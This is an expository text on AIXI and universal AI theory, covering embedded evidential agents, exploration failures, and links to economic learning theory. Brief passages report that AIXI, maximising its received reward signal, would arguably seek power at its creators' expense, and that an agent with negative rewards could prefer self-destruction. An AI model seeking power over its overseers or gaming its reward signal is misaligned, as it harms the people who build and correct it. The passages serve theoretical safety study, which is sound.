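*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops the evidential approach into a theory of learning agents. The agent's hypotheses are universes that each generate both its actions and its percepts. The agent updates the hypotheses' weights on both, then plans with the resulting predictions of percepts given actions, as joint AIXI does.

The agent behaves differently from an ordinary Bayesian agent only if its prior links its own policy to its environment. In the box example, the model of the expert has such a link because it contains only two universes, one where the agent opens box 1 and the prize is in box 1, and one where the agent opens box 2 and the prize is in box 2. If it also contained the two universes where the agent opens the wrong box, and each of the four had a weight of 1/4, opening box 1 would leave the probability of a prize at 1/2.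 The paper proves more generally that an optimal planner acts exactly as if its actions were no evidence when the prior weight of each universe is the product of the weights of its policy and its environment.

Some links between programs are real, however. If two programs are copies of each other, share an origin, or have arrived at similar solutions to similar tasks, then what one does is evidence about the other. The universal prior always contains such links, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

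In the paper's example, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that they are identical. Each cares only about the current round. Each assigns prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other is a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same prior. Because the agents are identical, they always make the same choice, and every match is evidence for the copy hypothesis.

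Let p be an agent's current probability that the other is a copy. Choosing to cooperate instead of defect raises its forecast that the other cooperates by p. This is worth 2p, while cooperating costs 1, so the agent cooperates once p is above 1/2. If mₖ is the prior probability that a policy defects in each of the first k rounds against a defector, then after k rounds of mutual defection

p = α / (α + (1 − α) · mₖ).

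For example, suppose α = 0.2 and mₖ falls as follows.

| Rounds of mutual defection | mₖ | Probability of a copy | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Cooperate |

Both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If mₖ never fell below 0.25, they would defect forever, and their experience would never contradict their beliefs. The prior therefore determines whether they cooperate or defect, since the agents and the game are otherwise the same.

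The paper's convergence theorem covers both outcomes. It applies to infinitely repeated games in which every player sees all past actions and knows its own rewards. Each agent must play a best response to its beliefs and give every possible history a positive probability, so that its forecasts are defined even after actions it does not expect to take. Its prior must also contain a grain of truth, which here means that its mixture dominates the actual universe, including the agent's own behaviour.

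Under these conditions, the agents' forecasts of how the game will continue become arbitrarily accurate, with probability as close to 1 as desired. Each agent's policy is then a best response to nearly correct forecasts. The theorem does not guarantee correct beliefs about actions the agents never take. An agent may treat any departure from its habits as evidence that it is in a low-reward universe, and so never test that belief. For any deterministic policy and environment, the paper constructs beliefs that lock the agent into that policy.

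The grain of truth condition is the hardest to meet. The agent's policy depends on its prior, so changing the prior to include the agent's behaviour can change that behaviour. The expert model for the boxes fails the condition because it gives probability 0 to finding a frog, which a random chooser does half the time. The paper meets the condition with hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that use it, or with a related construction of its own.

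### Outside the world or part of it

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him. If his choices affect the game only through the buttons and the game has no other information about him, he can forecast correctly by treating his choices as interventions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* accepts this for agents that are separate from what they model. It argues that when an agent is inside its world, its deliberation is a process in that world, and treating the chosen action as an outside intervention discards information about similar agents.

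The agent with the boxes goes wrong because it models its own choices on the expert's habits. A model that included the agent's random choice would give the prize a probability of 1/2, even if the agent conditioned on its action. For the twins, a correct model would still link the two choices, because the same program makes both. An agent that treats its action as an intervention needs no model of how it chooses, so errors in such a model cannot mislead it, but it also cannot use a real link like the one between the twins. A better model of itself would not end the philosophical dispute, since a causal decision theorist would defect against a twin even with a perfect model of both.

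Everitt and colleagues point out that even their evidential agents are only partly inside the world, because the agents' models of the environment do not include their own reasoning. AIXI is entirely outside its environment, which can respond to its actions in any lower-semicomputable way but cannot overwrite its policy.

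## AIXI: planning with a universal prior in place of the known environment

AIXI plans the same way as AIμ, but replaces the true probabilities μ with a universal mixture ξ. Because the agent stands outside its environment, its actions are not evidence about that environment, so the hypotheses in ξ take them as inputs. AIXI has no separate procedure for learning or exploring.

### The formula term by term

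In cycle t, with a last cycle m, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₜ + … + rₘ) · Σ(q) 2^(−length of q),

where the sum over q covers every program that responds to the actions a₁…aₘ with the percepts e₁…eₘ on a fixed universal machine. Hutter (2005), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, presents this as the entire model in one line.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each program q is a complete candidate for the environment that reads actions one at a time and prints a percept, including a reward, after each. Every extra bit of length halves the program's weight, as in Solomonoff's prior. A program counts only if it outputs all the percepts the agent has received so far when given the agent's past actions, and then outputs the future percepts eₜ…eₘ that the agent is considering when given the future actions aₜ…aₘ. The weights of these programs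 add up to the weight of that future, and the brackets contain its total reward. The alternating maxima and sums are the expectimax procedure from AIμ.

AIμ's formula uses the probability of the future given the history. With ξ in place of μ, computing this would mean dividing by ξ's probability for the history. Hutter omits the division because the divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

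As with sequence prediction, one can also write ξ as an average over hypotheses. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines it as

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

and AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ. The sum runs over all lower-semicomputable chronological semimeasures ν, usually with weights 2^(−K(ν)). This class includes random environments, whereas each program q is deterministic. But Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, point out that a belief about deterministic programs is equivalent to a belief about this much larger class, for the same reason that Solomonoff's M covers random sources.

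### An example with three programs

Suppose an agent can go Left or Right, each percept is just a reward of 0 or 1, and there are only three programs:

- Left-pays has the code 0 and a weight of 1/2. It pays 1 for Left and 0 for Right.
- Right-pays has the code 10 and a weight of 1/4. It pays 1 for Right and 0 for Left.
- Deposit has the code 11 and a weight of 1/4. It pays 0 in the first cycle. After that it pays 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does, but only if the first action was Right. Otherwise it never pays anything.

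With one cycle to go, Left has an expected reward of 1/2 and Right 1/4. With more cycles, the agent must consider what it would do after each possible reward.

If the agent goes Left and receives 1, only Left-pays remains possible, so it keeps going Left. If it receives 0, Left-pays is ruled out and the agent switches to Right, which earns 1 per cycle under Right-pays and loses nothing under Deposit. With two cycles, going Left first is therefore worth 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25.

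If it goes Right and receives 1, only Right-pays remains possible, and it keeps going Right. If it receives 0, it switches to Left, which earns 1 per cycle under both Left-pays and Deposit. Over two cycles, the expected total reward is also 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.25.

| Cycles | Left first | Right first | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Left |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Either |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | Right |
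| 10 | 7.25 | 9.25 | Right |

Going Right first loses 1 under Left-pays and gains 1 under Right-pays, however many cycles there are, because the agent corrects a wrong first choice in the second cycle. Under Deposit, going Right first gains 1 in every cycle after the first. With n cycles, the advantage of Right is therefore −1/2 + 1/4 + (n − 1)/4 = (n − 2)/4.

Learning in this example consists entirely of eliminating programs. The remaining programs keep their original weights, so their shares of the total grow. Elimination also handles chance. A fair coin corresponds to many programs, one for each sequence of tosses, and each toss eliminates half the remaining weight, just as Bayes' rule would multiply the coin's weight by 1/2.

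The agent also takes into account what it will learn later. Comparing whole policies over three cycles shows this.

| Policy | Left-pays | Right-pays | Deposit | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Right, Left, Left | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Left, then switch if it paid 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Right, then switch if it paid 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |

The best fixed list of actions is Right, Left, Left, with an average of 1.75. Choosing the later actions based on the first reward raises the average to 2.25, so seeing that reward is worth 0.5. As with the unknown coin, AIXI explores when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up to get it.

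AIXI is optimal by definition in the sense that no policy earns more on average under the prior. In a particular environment, though, another policy may do better. In the table, if Left-pays is the true program, AIXI earns 2 over three cycles, while always going Left would earn 3.

### Unknown goals

Left-pays and Right-pays differ only in what they reward, so an agent that is unsure which is true is unsure of its goal. AIXI needs no separate mechanism for this, because the reward is part of the percept and every program specifies rewards as well as observations. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described the aim as solving "the problem of unknown goal and environment" in April 2000, eight months before the technical report that combined the two theories.

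A chess-playing AIXI, for example, does not know the rules or that it is supposed to win. If it receives 1 after each win and 0 otherwise, it gradually rules out programs that reward something else. The reward can depend on the entire history, as it does in Deposit, provided a program can compute it.

Rewards must be bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under some further assumptions, if utility is unbounded and the hypotheses include all computable functions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This is because a program's weight halves with each extra bit, but the largest number a program can specify grows much faster than its weight shrinks, so very improbable programs can dominate the average.

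Treating reward as a percept also means that AIXI maximises the signal it receives, whatever its designers meant it to measure. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this would arguably lead AIXI to seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. They therefore generalise AIXI to utility functions that assign a number directly to each history, with or without rewards.

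A continuous utility function guarantees that a best policy exists. Continuity means that a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to any desired accuracy. Suppose pressing a button for the first time in cycle t is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth 0. This function is not continuous, and it has no best policy because pressing one cycle later is always better.

A general utility function must also assign values to histories that end, because some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite number of percepts. The values of these histories depend on what it means for the percepts to stop.

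### When the percepts stop

Like Solomonoff's M, ξ is only a semimeasure, because some programs stop producing output. This makes little difference for prediction. Suppose the probabilities for the next symbol add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 makes them add up to 1 and scales the expected loss of every guess by the same factor, so the best guess stays the same.

The missing probability can affect an agent's choice because it may depend on the action. Some programs stop producing output after one action but not after another, so rescaling can raise the value of one action more than that of another.

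Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the problem with a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the percepts stop for good. The reward in cycle t has weight 2⁻ᵗ, so an agent that always takes action 1 gets a total of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. The value of always taking action 2 depends on how one treats the missing probability.

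| Treatment of histories that stop | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the rewards received before the stop | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Count nothing from these histories | 1 | 0 | Action 1 |
| Rescale, as if the percepts could not stop | 1 | 2 | Action 2 |
| Assume the worst continuation, a reward of 1 forever | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |

The top row treats the missing probability as a chance of death. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) develops this interpretation. It proves that the value of every policy would stay the same if the environment moved to a permanent state with a reward of 0 instead of ceasing to produce percepts. AIXI thus behaves as if death were worth 0, although nobody explicitly assigned it that value.

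Death is the worst possible outcome when all rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best when they are between −1 and 0. In the perilous environment, subtracting 3 from both rewards makes them −2 and −1. Always taking action 1 is then worth −2, while always taking action 2 is worth −1/3, so the agent prefers the action that may kill it. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, but they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

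The second row corresponds to the one-line formula with its last cycle, m, moved ever further into the future. That formula multiplies the total reward by the probability of the whole history up to cycle m, so a history that stops earlier contributes nothing, not even the rewards already received. The Bellman form counts each reward when it arrives. The two forms agree for μ, but *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that they can disagree for a semimeasure. In its example, one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and the other gives a tiny reward followed by 0s forever. An agent using the one-line formula takes the tiny reward, so it does not maximise expected reward. An agent using the Bellman form does, and Wyeth and Hutter treat that form as the standard definition of value.

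Under the death interpretation, AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. Suppose one environment ends with probability 0.1 in each cycle, and another gives the same percepts but never ends. Each cycle the agent survives multiplies the ratio of the first environment's weight to the second's by 0.9. After 50 cycles, the ratio has fallen to about 0.5 per cent of its initial value. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the first environment, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle approaches zero even if the true risk does not.

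This applies only to the actions the agent takes. If AIXI never jumps off a cliff, the hypotheses that jumping is fatal and that jumping is harmless predict the same percepts, so neither loses weight to the other. AIXI can be nearly certain that it will survive while still believing that a jump would kill it.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. A program may stop producing output because it is a defective model, even though the world it was supposed to predict continues. AIXI cannot exclude all such programs, since no algorithm can identify them all. Wyeth and Hutter therefore propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

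For this they use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value. If the utility u is never negative, the integral is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that ν gives to histories with a utility of at least b. For a full probability distribution, this is the ordinary expected value. For the semimeasures in this theory, it is the lowest expected value among all full distributions that give every event at least as much probability as ν does. In effect, it assigns the missing probability to the worst possible continuations, as in the bottom row.

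If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, and the integral agrees with the death interpretation. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, so the agent loses less reward from a stop, and action 2 becomes better. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and that a well-founded method of rescaling might be preferable.

### What Bayesian adaptive control already had

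Agents that plan under a prior predate AIXI. Bellman and Kalaba's 1959 controller revised its estimate of an unknown probability and accounted for future revisions when choosing actions. J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* extended the approach to MDPs with unknown transition probabilities, which researchers later called Bayes-adaptive MDPs. The planner solves the Bellman equations for belief states, which here combine the current state with the planner's beliefs about the transition probabilities.

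Suppose a machine has broken down in 2 of its 8 uses, and its owner initially considered every breakdown probability equally likely. Laplace's rule puts the chance of a breakdown in the next use at 3/10. The owner knows that this figure will become 4/11 if the machine breaks down and 3/11 if it does not. By planning with these future beliefs, she can work out whether another trial is worthwhile. The three-program example combines planning and learning in the same way.

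In his April 2000 paper, Hutter says there is nothing new in AIμ, which he describes as the essence of sequential decision theory. AIμ is already a Bayesian learner when μ represents uncertainty about a deterministic environment, and AIXI is the special case in which that uncertainty follows the universal prior.

Hutter also argues that existing methods for unknown environments were ad hoc, worked only in restricted domains or had serious problems with exploration. The last criticism applies to the practical reinforcement learning algorithms he cites, but not to exact Bayesian planning, because a Bayes-adaptive planner explores optimally with respect to its prior, just as AIXI does. The planner's weaknesses are its restricted set of hypotheses, which AIXI removes, and the amount of computation it requires, which AIXI does not solve.

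| | Bayes-adaptive MDP | AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible environments | MDPs with a known list of states | All computable environments |
| Record of the past | Current state and counts of transitions | Entire history |
| Prior | Chosen for the problem | Based on program length |
| Rewards | Usually known in advance | Part of each hypothesis |

Because AIXI drops the Markov assumption, it can learn from situations that never repeat, whereas counting transitions works only if the same states recur. For example, a lock might require one digit a day, show the correct digit afterwards, and use the successive digits of π. If each day is a separate state, no state recurs and the counts never help. If all days are the same state, the counts give each digit a probability of about 1/10. AIXI's class contains a short program that prints the digits of π, and this program soon outweighs the others. Genewein,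 Franklin and colleagues (2026) stress in *From AGI to ASI* that the class also includes environments whose rules change over time and environments in which some mistakes are irreversible.

Sunehag and Hutter derive AIXI from four principles, which help to show which parts of AIXI are new. Rationality requires an agent's choices among bets to be consistent, so that if it accepts two bets separately, for example, it must also accept their sum. From such axioms they prove that the agent must choose as if it had assigned probabilities to the possible environments. Time consistency requires the relative weights of the hypotheses that still fit the data to stay the same, which leads to Bayes' rule. Bayesian adaptive control already followed these two principles.

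AIXI's universal prior comes from the principles of computability and indifference. Under computability, each hypothesis is a program. Indifference gives 0 and 1 the same probability at each bit of a program, so a program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a box that contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. If the first bit of the code separates vegetables from fruit and a second bit separates the two fruits, the carrot has probability 1/2 and each fruit has probability 1/4. If each object has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, each has probability 1/3. The prior therefore depends on the choice of code as well as on indifference. AIXI uses the code of a universal machine, whose weights are at least a constant fraction of those from any other computable code.

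### The conjecture of universal optimality

In his report of December 2000, Hutter calls an agent universal if it does not depend on μ and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. He calls a universal agent universally optimal if no program can solve problems or learn significantly faster, measured in cycles of interaction. He expects AIXI to be universally optimal and calls this "our main claim", but does not prove it. The 2003 exposition still presents it as an expectation and says that much of the remaining work is to define it more rigorously.

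Hutter's first reason was that Solomonoff's convergence theorem holds for every computable environment, with the same bound up to a constant, whatever actions the agent takes. He calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof because every hypothesis receives the same ones. AIμ is optimal when μ is known, so one might expect an agent whose forecasts approach μ to act more and more like AIμ. Hutter also argued by analogy with prediction, where he had proved that the universal predictor's losses stay close to those of the informed predictor.

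Hutter saw a gap in this argument. The theorem guarantees accurate forecasts for the history that actually occurs, but AIXI chooses by comparing many possible futures, most of which never happen. He noted that a similar gap had not prevented good error bounds for prediction, and he hoped the same would be true for actions.

Hutter also defined an order of intelligence, in which one policy ranks at least as high as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every history. AIXI ranks first because it is defined to maximise this expected reward. He acknowledged that someone would still have to prove that the order is a reliable measure of intelligence, and that such a proof would establish universal optimality.

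On the web page for his 2005 book, Hutter offers 100 to 500 euros for progress on bounds for AIXI's performance after a finite number of cycles, which he calls one of the core open questions. The case for the conjecture has weakened, because accurate forecasts along the path an agent takes do not ensure good actions, and because Leike and Hutter showed that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

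## Why accurate prediction does not ensure good action

Hutter's argument for AIXI's universal optimality began with the fact that its predictions become accurate. But this accuracy is guaranteed only for the actions AIXI takes, and choosing well also requires knowing what the other actions would have led to. An agent can therefore correctly predict everything it observes and still choose the worse action forever.

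### What carries over from prediction

Solomonoff's convergence proof still works because actions appear in it only as conditions. The total expected squared error of the percept predictions is therefore still at most K(μ) · ln 2, whatever policy the agent follows.

Merging also holds when a policy chooses actions. Let μ^π be the distribution over histories when policy π acts in μ, and ξ^π the corresponding distribution for ξ. Each assigns a history the environment's probability for the percepts times the policy's probability for the actions. The policy's factor is the same in both, and ξ dominates μ as before, so ξ^π assigns every history at least w times the probability that μ^π assigns it, where w is the weight of μ in ξ. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem then implies that ξ^π merges with μ^π.

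From this Leike proves that the agent learns the value of its own policy. He scales the discount weights so that every value lies between 0 and 1. If two distributions over the future never differ by more than d in the probability of any event, the values they give a policy differ by at most d. Merging makes d shrink to zero, so as the history h grows,

V_ξ^π(h) − V_μ^π(h) → 0 with probability 1,

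where the subscript names the environment in which the policy is valued. This is on-policy value convergence. Hutter's 2005 book contains a weaker version, in which the difference shrinks to zero on average. Leike also proves the result for an agent that trusts one hypothesis at a time, namely the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data.

The theorem holds for every policy, however bad. For example, an agent that always turns left will learn how much reward it gets from doing so.

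### The missing forecasts

Suppose AIXI follows π, and σ is some other policy. AIXI prefers π because V_ξ^π is at least as high as V_ξ^σ. For π to be a good choice, V_μ^π must also be at least nearly as high as V_μ^σ. On-policy convergence brings V_ξ^π close to V_μ^π but does not apply to σ, because the agent does not observe the data that σ would produce.

Only one kind of error about σ does lasting harm. If AIXI's estimate of σ is correct or too high, then

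V_μ^σ ≤ V_ξ^σ ≤ V_ξ^π ≈ V_μ^π,

so σ is at best slightly better than π. If the estimate is too low, σ may be much better, and AIXI has no reason to try it.

Hutter formulated a condition that would close the gap. Let a and e be the action and percept that actually occur after history h. He calls an environment uniform if there is a constant c such that

|μ(e′ | h a′) − ξ(e′ | h a′)| ≤ c · |μ(e | h a) − ξ(e | h a)|

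for every alternative action a′ and percept e′. The forecasts for actions not taken then improve along with the forecasts for those taken. If the environment is uniform and the horizon is bounded, AIXI's wrong decisions, weighted by how much they cost, become a vanishing share of all its decisions. The weighting is necessary because a tiny forecast error can reverse the order of two actions with almost equal values, which costs almost nothing.

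If all the hypotheses are passive, each forecast is the same for every action. If there are also only two possible percepts, and their probabilities add up to 1, the condition holds with c = 1. In an active environment, experience with some actions can also teach an agent about others. For example, a chess player who has lost with one opening has learned rules that apply to every other opening. But Hutter concedes that some relevant environments are not uniform, and things can go wrong even in a very simple one.

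### An arm the agent never tries

An agent chooses one of two slot-machine arms in every round. The known arm always pays 0.6. The unknown arm pays either 1 in every round, with a prior probability of 10 per cent, or 0 in every round. One try would reveal which. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Playing the known arm forever is worth 6. If the agent tries the unknown arm first and it pays 1, the agent stays with it and gets 10. If it pays 0, the agent goes back to the known arm, which is then worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Trying the unknown arm is therefore worth

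0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 5.86,

which is less than 6, so the Bayes-optimal agent plays the known arm. Both hypotheses predict the resulting payoff of 0.6 with certainty, so the probability that the unknown arm pays 1 stays at 10 per cent. The agent faces the same choice in the next round and makes it the same way, and it never tries the unknown arm.

The agent expects a reward of 0.6 and receives 0.6, so its forecasts about what it sees are all correct, as is its estimate of its own policy's value. But if the unknown arm gives a reward of 1, the agent loses 0.4 per round forever. Its forecast for that arm remains off by 0.9 while its error for the known arm is 0, so no constant c satisfies Hutter's condition.

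Suppose an onlooker with the same prior sees what the unknown arm would have paid in each round. If it pays 1, her first forecast is off by 0.9 and all later ones are correct. The squared errors for the two possible payoffs add up to 1.62, which is within the convergence proof's limit of ln 10, or about 2.30, for a hypothesis with a weight of 0.1. The agent reasons in the same way but never sees the unknown arm's payoffs.

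The agent considers exploring. Trying the arm has a 10 per cent chance of gaining 4 and a 90 per cent chance of losing 0.6, so the expected loss of 0.54 outweighs the expected gain of 0.40.

A more patient agent would try the arm.

| Discount factor | Known arm forever | Unknown arm first | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.74 | Known arm |
| 0.9 | 6.00 | 5.86 | Known arm |
| 0.95 | 12.00 | 12.26 | Unknown arm |
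| 0.99 | 60.00 | 63.46 | Unknown arm |

The two are equal at a discount factor of 25/27, or about 0.926. But for any fixed discount factor below 1, the agent still won't try the arm if its prior probability that the arm gives a reward of 1 is low enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, that probability must be above about 1.5 per cent. A universal prior gives many environments far less weight than that, and with a badly chosen universal machine, these can include environments where the agent needs to explore. Leike and Hutter conclude that no universal prior makes AIXI explore enough, and that the prior's bias never disappears.

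### Heaven and hell

In the bandit example, the policy of trying the unknown arm once and then playing the better arm loses at most 0.6, whichever hypothesis is true. Hutter gives an example with two possible environments where no policy does well in both. The agent's first action, 0 or 1, sends it permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. Action 0 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 1 does in the other.

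An agent that knows which environment it is in earns m over m cycles. Any other agent must pick its first action without evidence. Whichever action it picks, it earns nothing in the environment where the other action was right. If it tosses a coin, it earns an average of m/2 in either environment, half of what the informed agent earns.

Hutter calls a policy self-optimising if its average reward per cycle approaches that of the informed agent. No policy, including AIXI, can be self-optimising in both of these environments. The universal predictor does not have this problem, because a wrong first guess adds at most 1 to its total loss.

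Hutter thought it unfair to blame an agent heavily for one uninformed decision. He therefore proposed a more lenient test, which counts how often AIXI's action differs from the one AIμ would take after the same history. In hell all actions are equally good, so an agent there has made only one wrong decision. But an agent that never tries the unknown arm does badly on this test.

| First 100 cycles | Wrong first action in heaven and hell | Never trying an arm that pays 1 |
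|---|---|---|
| Reward lost | 100 | 40 |
| Wrong decisions | 1 | 100 |
| Could one policy do well in every possible environment? | No | Yes |

Hutter expected AIXI to pass the lenient test in every relevant environment as its horizon grows without limit. The bandit example does not contradict this, because its agent has a fixed discount factor of 0.9.

### One right answer among a million

Bounds like those for prediction can fail even when the agent can correct every mistake. In another of Hutter's examples, one of N possible actions always gives a reward of 1, and all the others always give 0. Once the agent finds the right action, it knows what to do from then on. But it must try the actions one at a time, so for any fixed order there is an environment in which the right action comes last, after N − 1 errors.

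Hutter chooses the right action from those that take about log₂ N bits to describe, where N is the number of possible actions. The complexity K of the environment is then also about log₂ N, and the number of errors can reach about 2^K. With K = 20, there are about a million possible actions and up to about a million errors. For a deterministic sequence of the same complexity, the universal predictor makes at most 27 errors, because the bound is 2 · ln 2 · 20 ≈ 27.7.

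Prediction and action differ in how much can be learned from each error. Suppose a predictor has a million equally likely candidate sequences and always guesses the next bit that most of them predict. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half the remaining candidates, so the predictor makes at most about 20 errors. In Hutter's example, a wrong action eliminates only one candidate out of a million.

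The same thing happens with a lock that has a 20-digit binary code, which allows 1,048,576 possible codes. The number of wrong attempts depends on what the lock shows after each one.

| What the lock shows after a wrong code | Most wrong attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Only that the code is wrong | 1,048,575 |
| The position of the first wrong digit | 20 |
| The correct code | 1 |

The code takes 20 bits to describe in all three cases, so its complexity alone cannot determine how quickly an agent learns it. Hutter concludes that any useful bound for AIXI must depend on other properties of the environment or apply only to restricted classes of environments. A bound of 2^K is usually worthless because he is mainly interested in agents that live for far fewer than 2^K cycles.

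Such a bound can become useful once the agent has learned about the environment in another way. As with the sequence that repeats one picture, the number of bits needed to describe μ given the history so far then replaces K. If the agent reads a note that gives 17 of the lock's 20 digits, only 8 codes remain, and it needs at most 7 wrong attempts.

### Sellers who settle on the wrong price

Before AIXI, economists had found that an agent can plan optimally and still never learn the truth. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, considered a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. Each price is like an arm of a bandit, because the seller sees how many customers buy at the price he charges but not how many would have bought at another.

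Rothschild showed that a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices to maximise discounted profit over an infinite horizon is not, in general, certain to eventually learn the true demand. In 1984 McLennan found that learning can also remain incomplete when the seller can choose any price in a continuous range. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) summarise both results in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*.

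In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller can keep making sales without learning how price affects demand. At price p, a customer buys with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under one hypothesis and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. At a price of 1, both probabilities are 0.5, so sales at that price provide no evidence about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose the seller gives the second hypothesis a probability of 2/3. He then estimates the chance of a sale as 1 − 0.5p, so his expected revenue per customer is p · (1 − 0.5p), which is highest at p = 1. If he always charges the price with the highest expected revenue from the next customer, he charges 1, learns nothing about which hypothesis is true, and so keeps charging 1. He earns an average of 0.5 per customer, as he predicted, but he could earn more under either hypothesis. Under the first he could earn 0.544 by charging 0.78, and under the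 second 0.533 by charging 1.33.

Harrison and colleagues show that the prices of such a short-sighted seller can converge to the uninformative price even if the seller doesn't start with this exact belief. McLennan had shown that, for suitably chosen demand curves, this can happen with positive probability even to a seller who fully accounts for the value of information. Any seller who keeps prices far enough from the uninformative price identifies the true demand exponentially fast.

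Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied the problem more generally. Their agent controls a random process with unknown parameters over an infinite horizon, discounts future reward, and can give up present reward for information. They prove that under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but the limit need not give the true parameters a probability of 1. They also describe a class of problems in which the optimal policy leaves learning incomplete. In the bandit example, the agent's beliefs converge trivially because they stay at 10 per cent.

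### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists encountered the same problem when they asked what players learn by playing a game many times. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, which include what they would do in situations that never arise. But players who learn only from experience have no data about those situations.

Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined an equilibrium weaker than Nash equilibrium. Each player's strategy must be a best response to his beliefs, and these beliefs must be correct about everything that happens during play, but they may be wrong about what would happen if someone played differently. No player then ever observes anything that contradicts his beliefs, however often the game is repeated.

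In a game against nature, the agent that never tries the unknown arm satisfies both requirements, because its policy is optimal given its beliefs and its beliefs about what it observes are correct. On-policy convergence means that the second requirement also holds, in the limit, in any computable environment, even one in which no situation recurs.

Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, list four reasons the result may not be a Nash equilibrium. Two players may have different beliefs about what a third would do. A player may believe that his opponents' untested choices are correlated. People who take the same role in a large population may have different beliefs. Finally, the players may not know the probabilities of chance events, as in the bandit example.

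In a two-player game with known chance probabilities and one person in each role, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. The 1993 paper also claimed a theorem for games with more players that required beliefs to meet a condition called consistency. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) disproved that theorem with a counterexample and proved a replacement with a stricter condition.

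Fudenberg and Levine give a simplified example from monetary policy. A government chooses high or low inflation. Low inflation is worth 1 to it and low unemployment is worth 2. Unemployment is in fact low under either policy, but the government believes that low inflation would make it high. It therefore expects 2 from high inflation and 1 from low inflation, so it chooses high inflation and receives the 2 it expected. Low inflation would have given it 3. (The paper states the government's payoff as 1, which does not fit its own numbers.)

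Acting on the opposite mistake produces the evidence that corrects it. Suppose a ruler takes one unit of a peasant's corn in peacetime and all four units in wartime. An adviser notices that high taxes bring in more and recommends them at all times. When the ruler follows this advice, the peasant stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake. This is an example of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a relationship observed under one policy may not hold under another.

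Fudenberg and Levine simulated both kinds of mistake with a two-armed bandit. The old arm always gives a reward of 0, while the new arm gives 1 or −1 at random. The last two columns show how often the agent uses the better arm, with later rounds discounted.

| True average of new arm | Agent's initial estimate | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 10% | 39% |
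| −0.5 | 0.5 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0% | 51% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0% | 0% |

In the first two rows, the agent overestimates the new arm. It always discovers its mistake, but only after losing some reward. In the last two rows, it underestimates the new arm. With a discount factor of 0.5, it never tries the arm. With 0.9, it tries the arm only when its initial estimate is −0.2, and even then a run of bad luck can make it return to the old arm permanently. The 51 per cent is an average over agents that found the better arm and agents that gave up on it.

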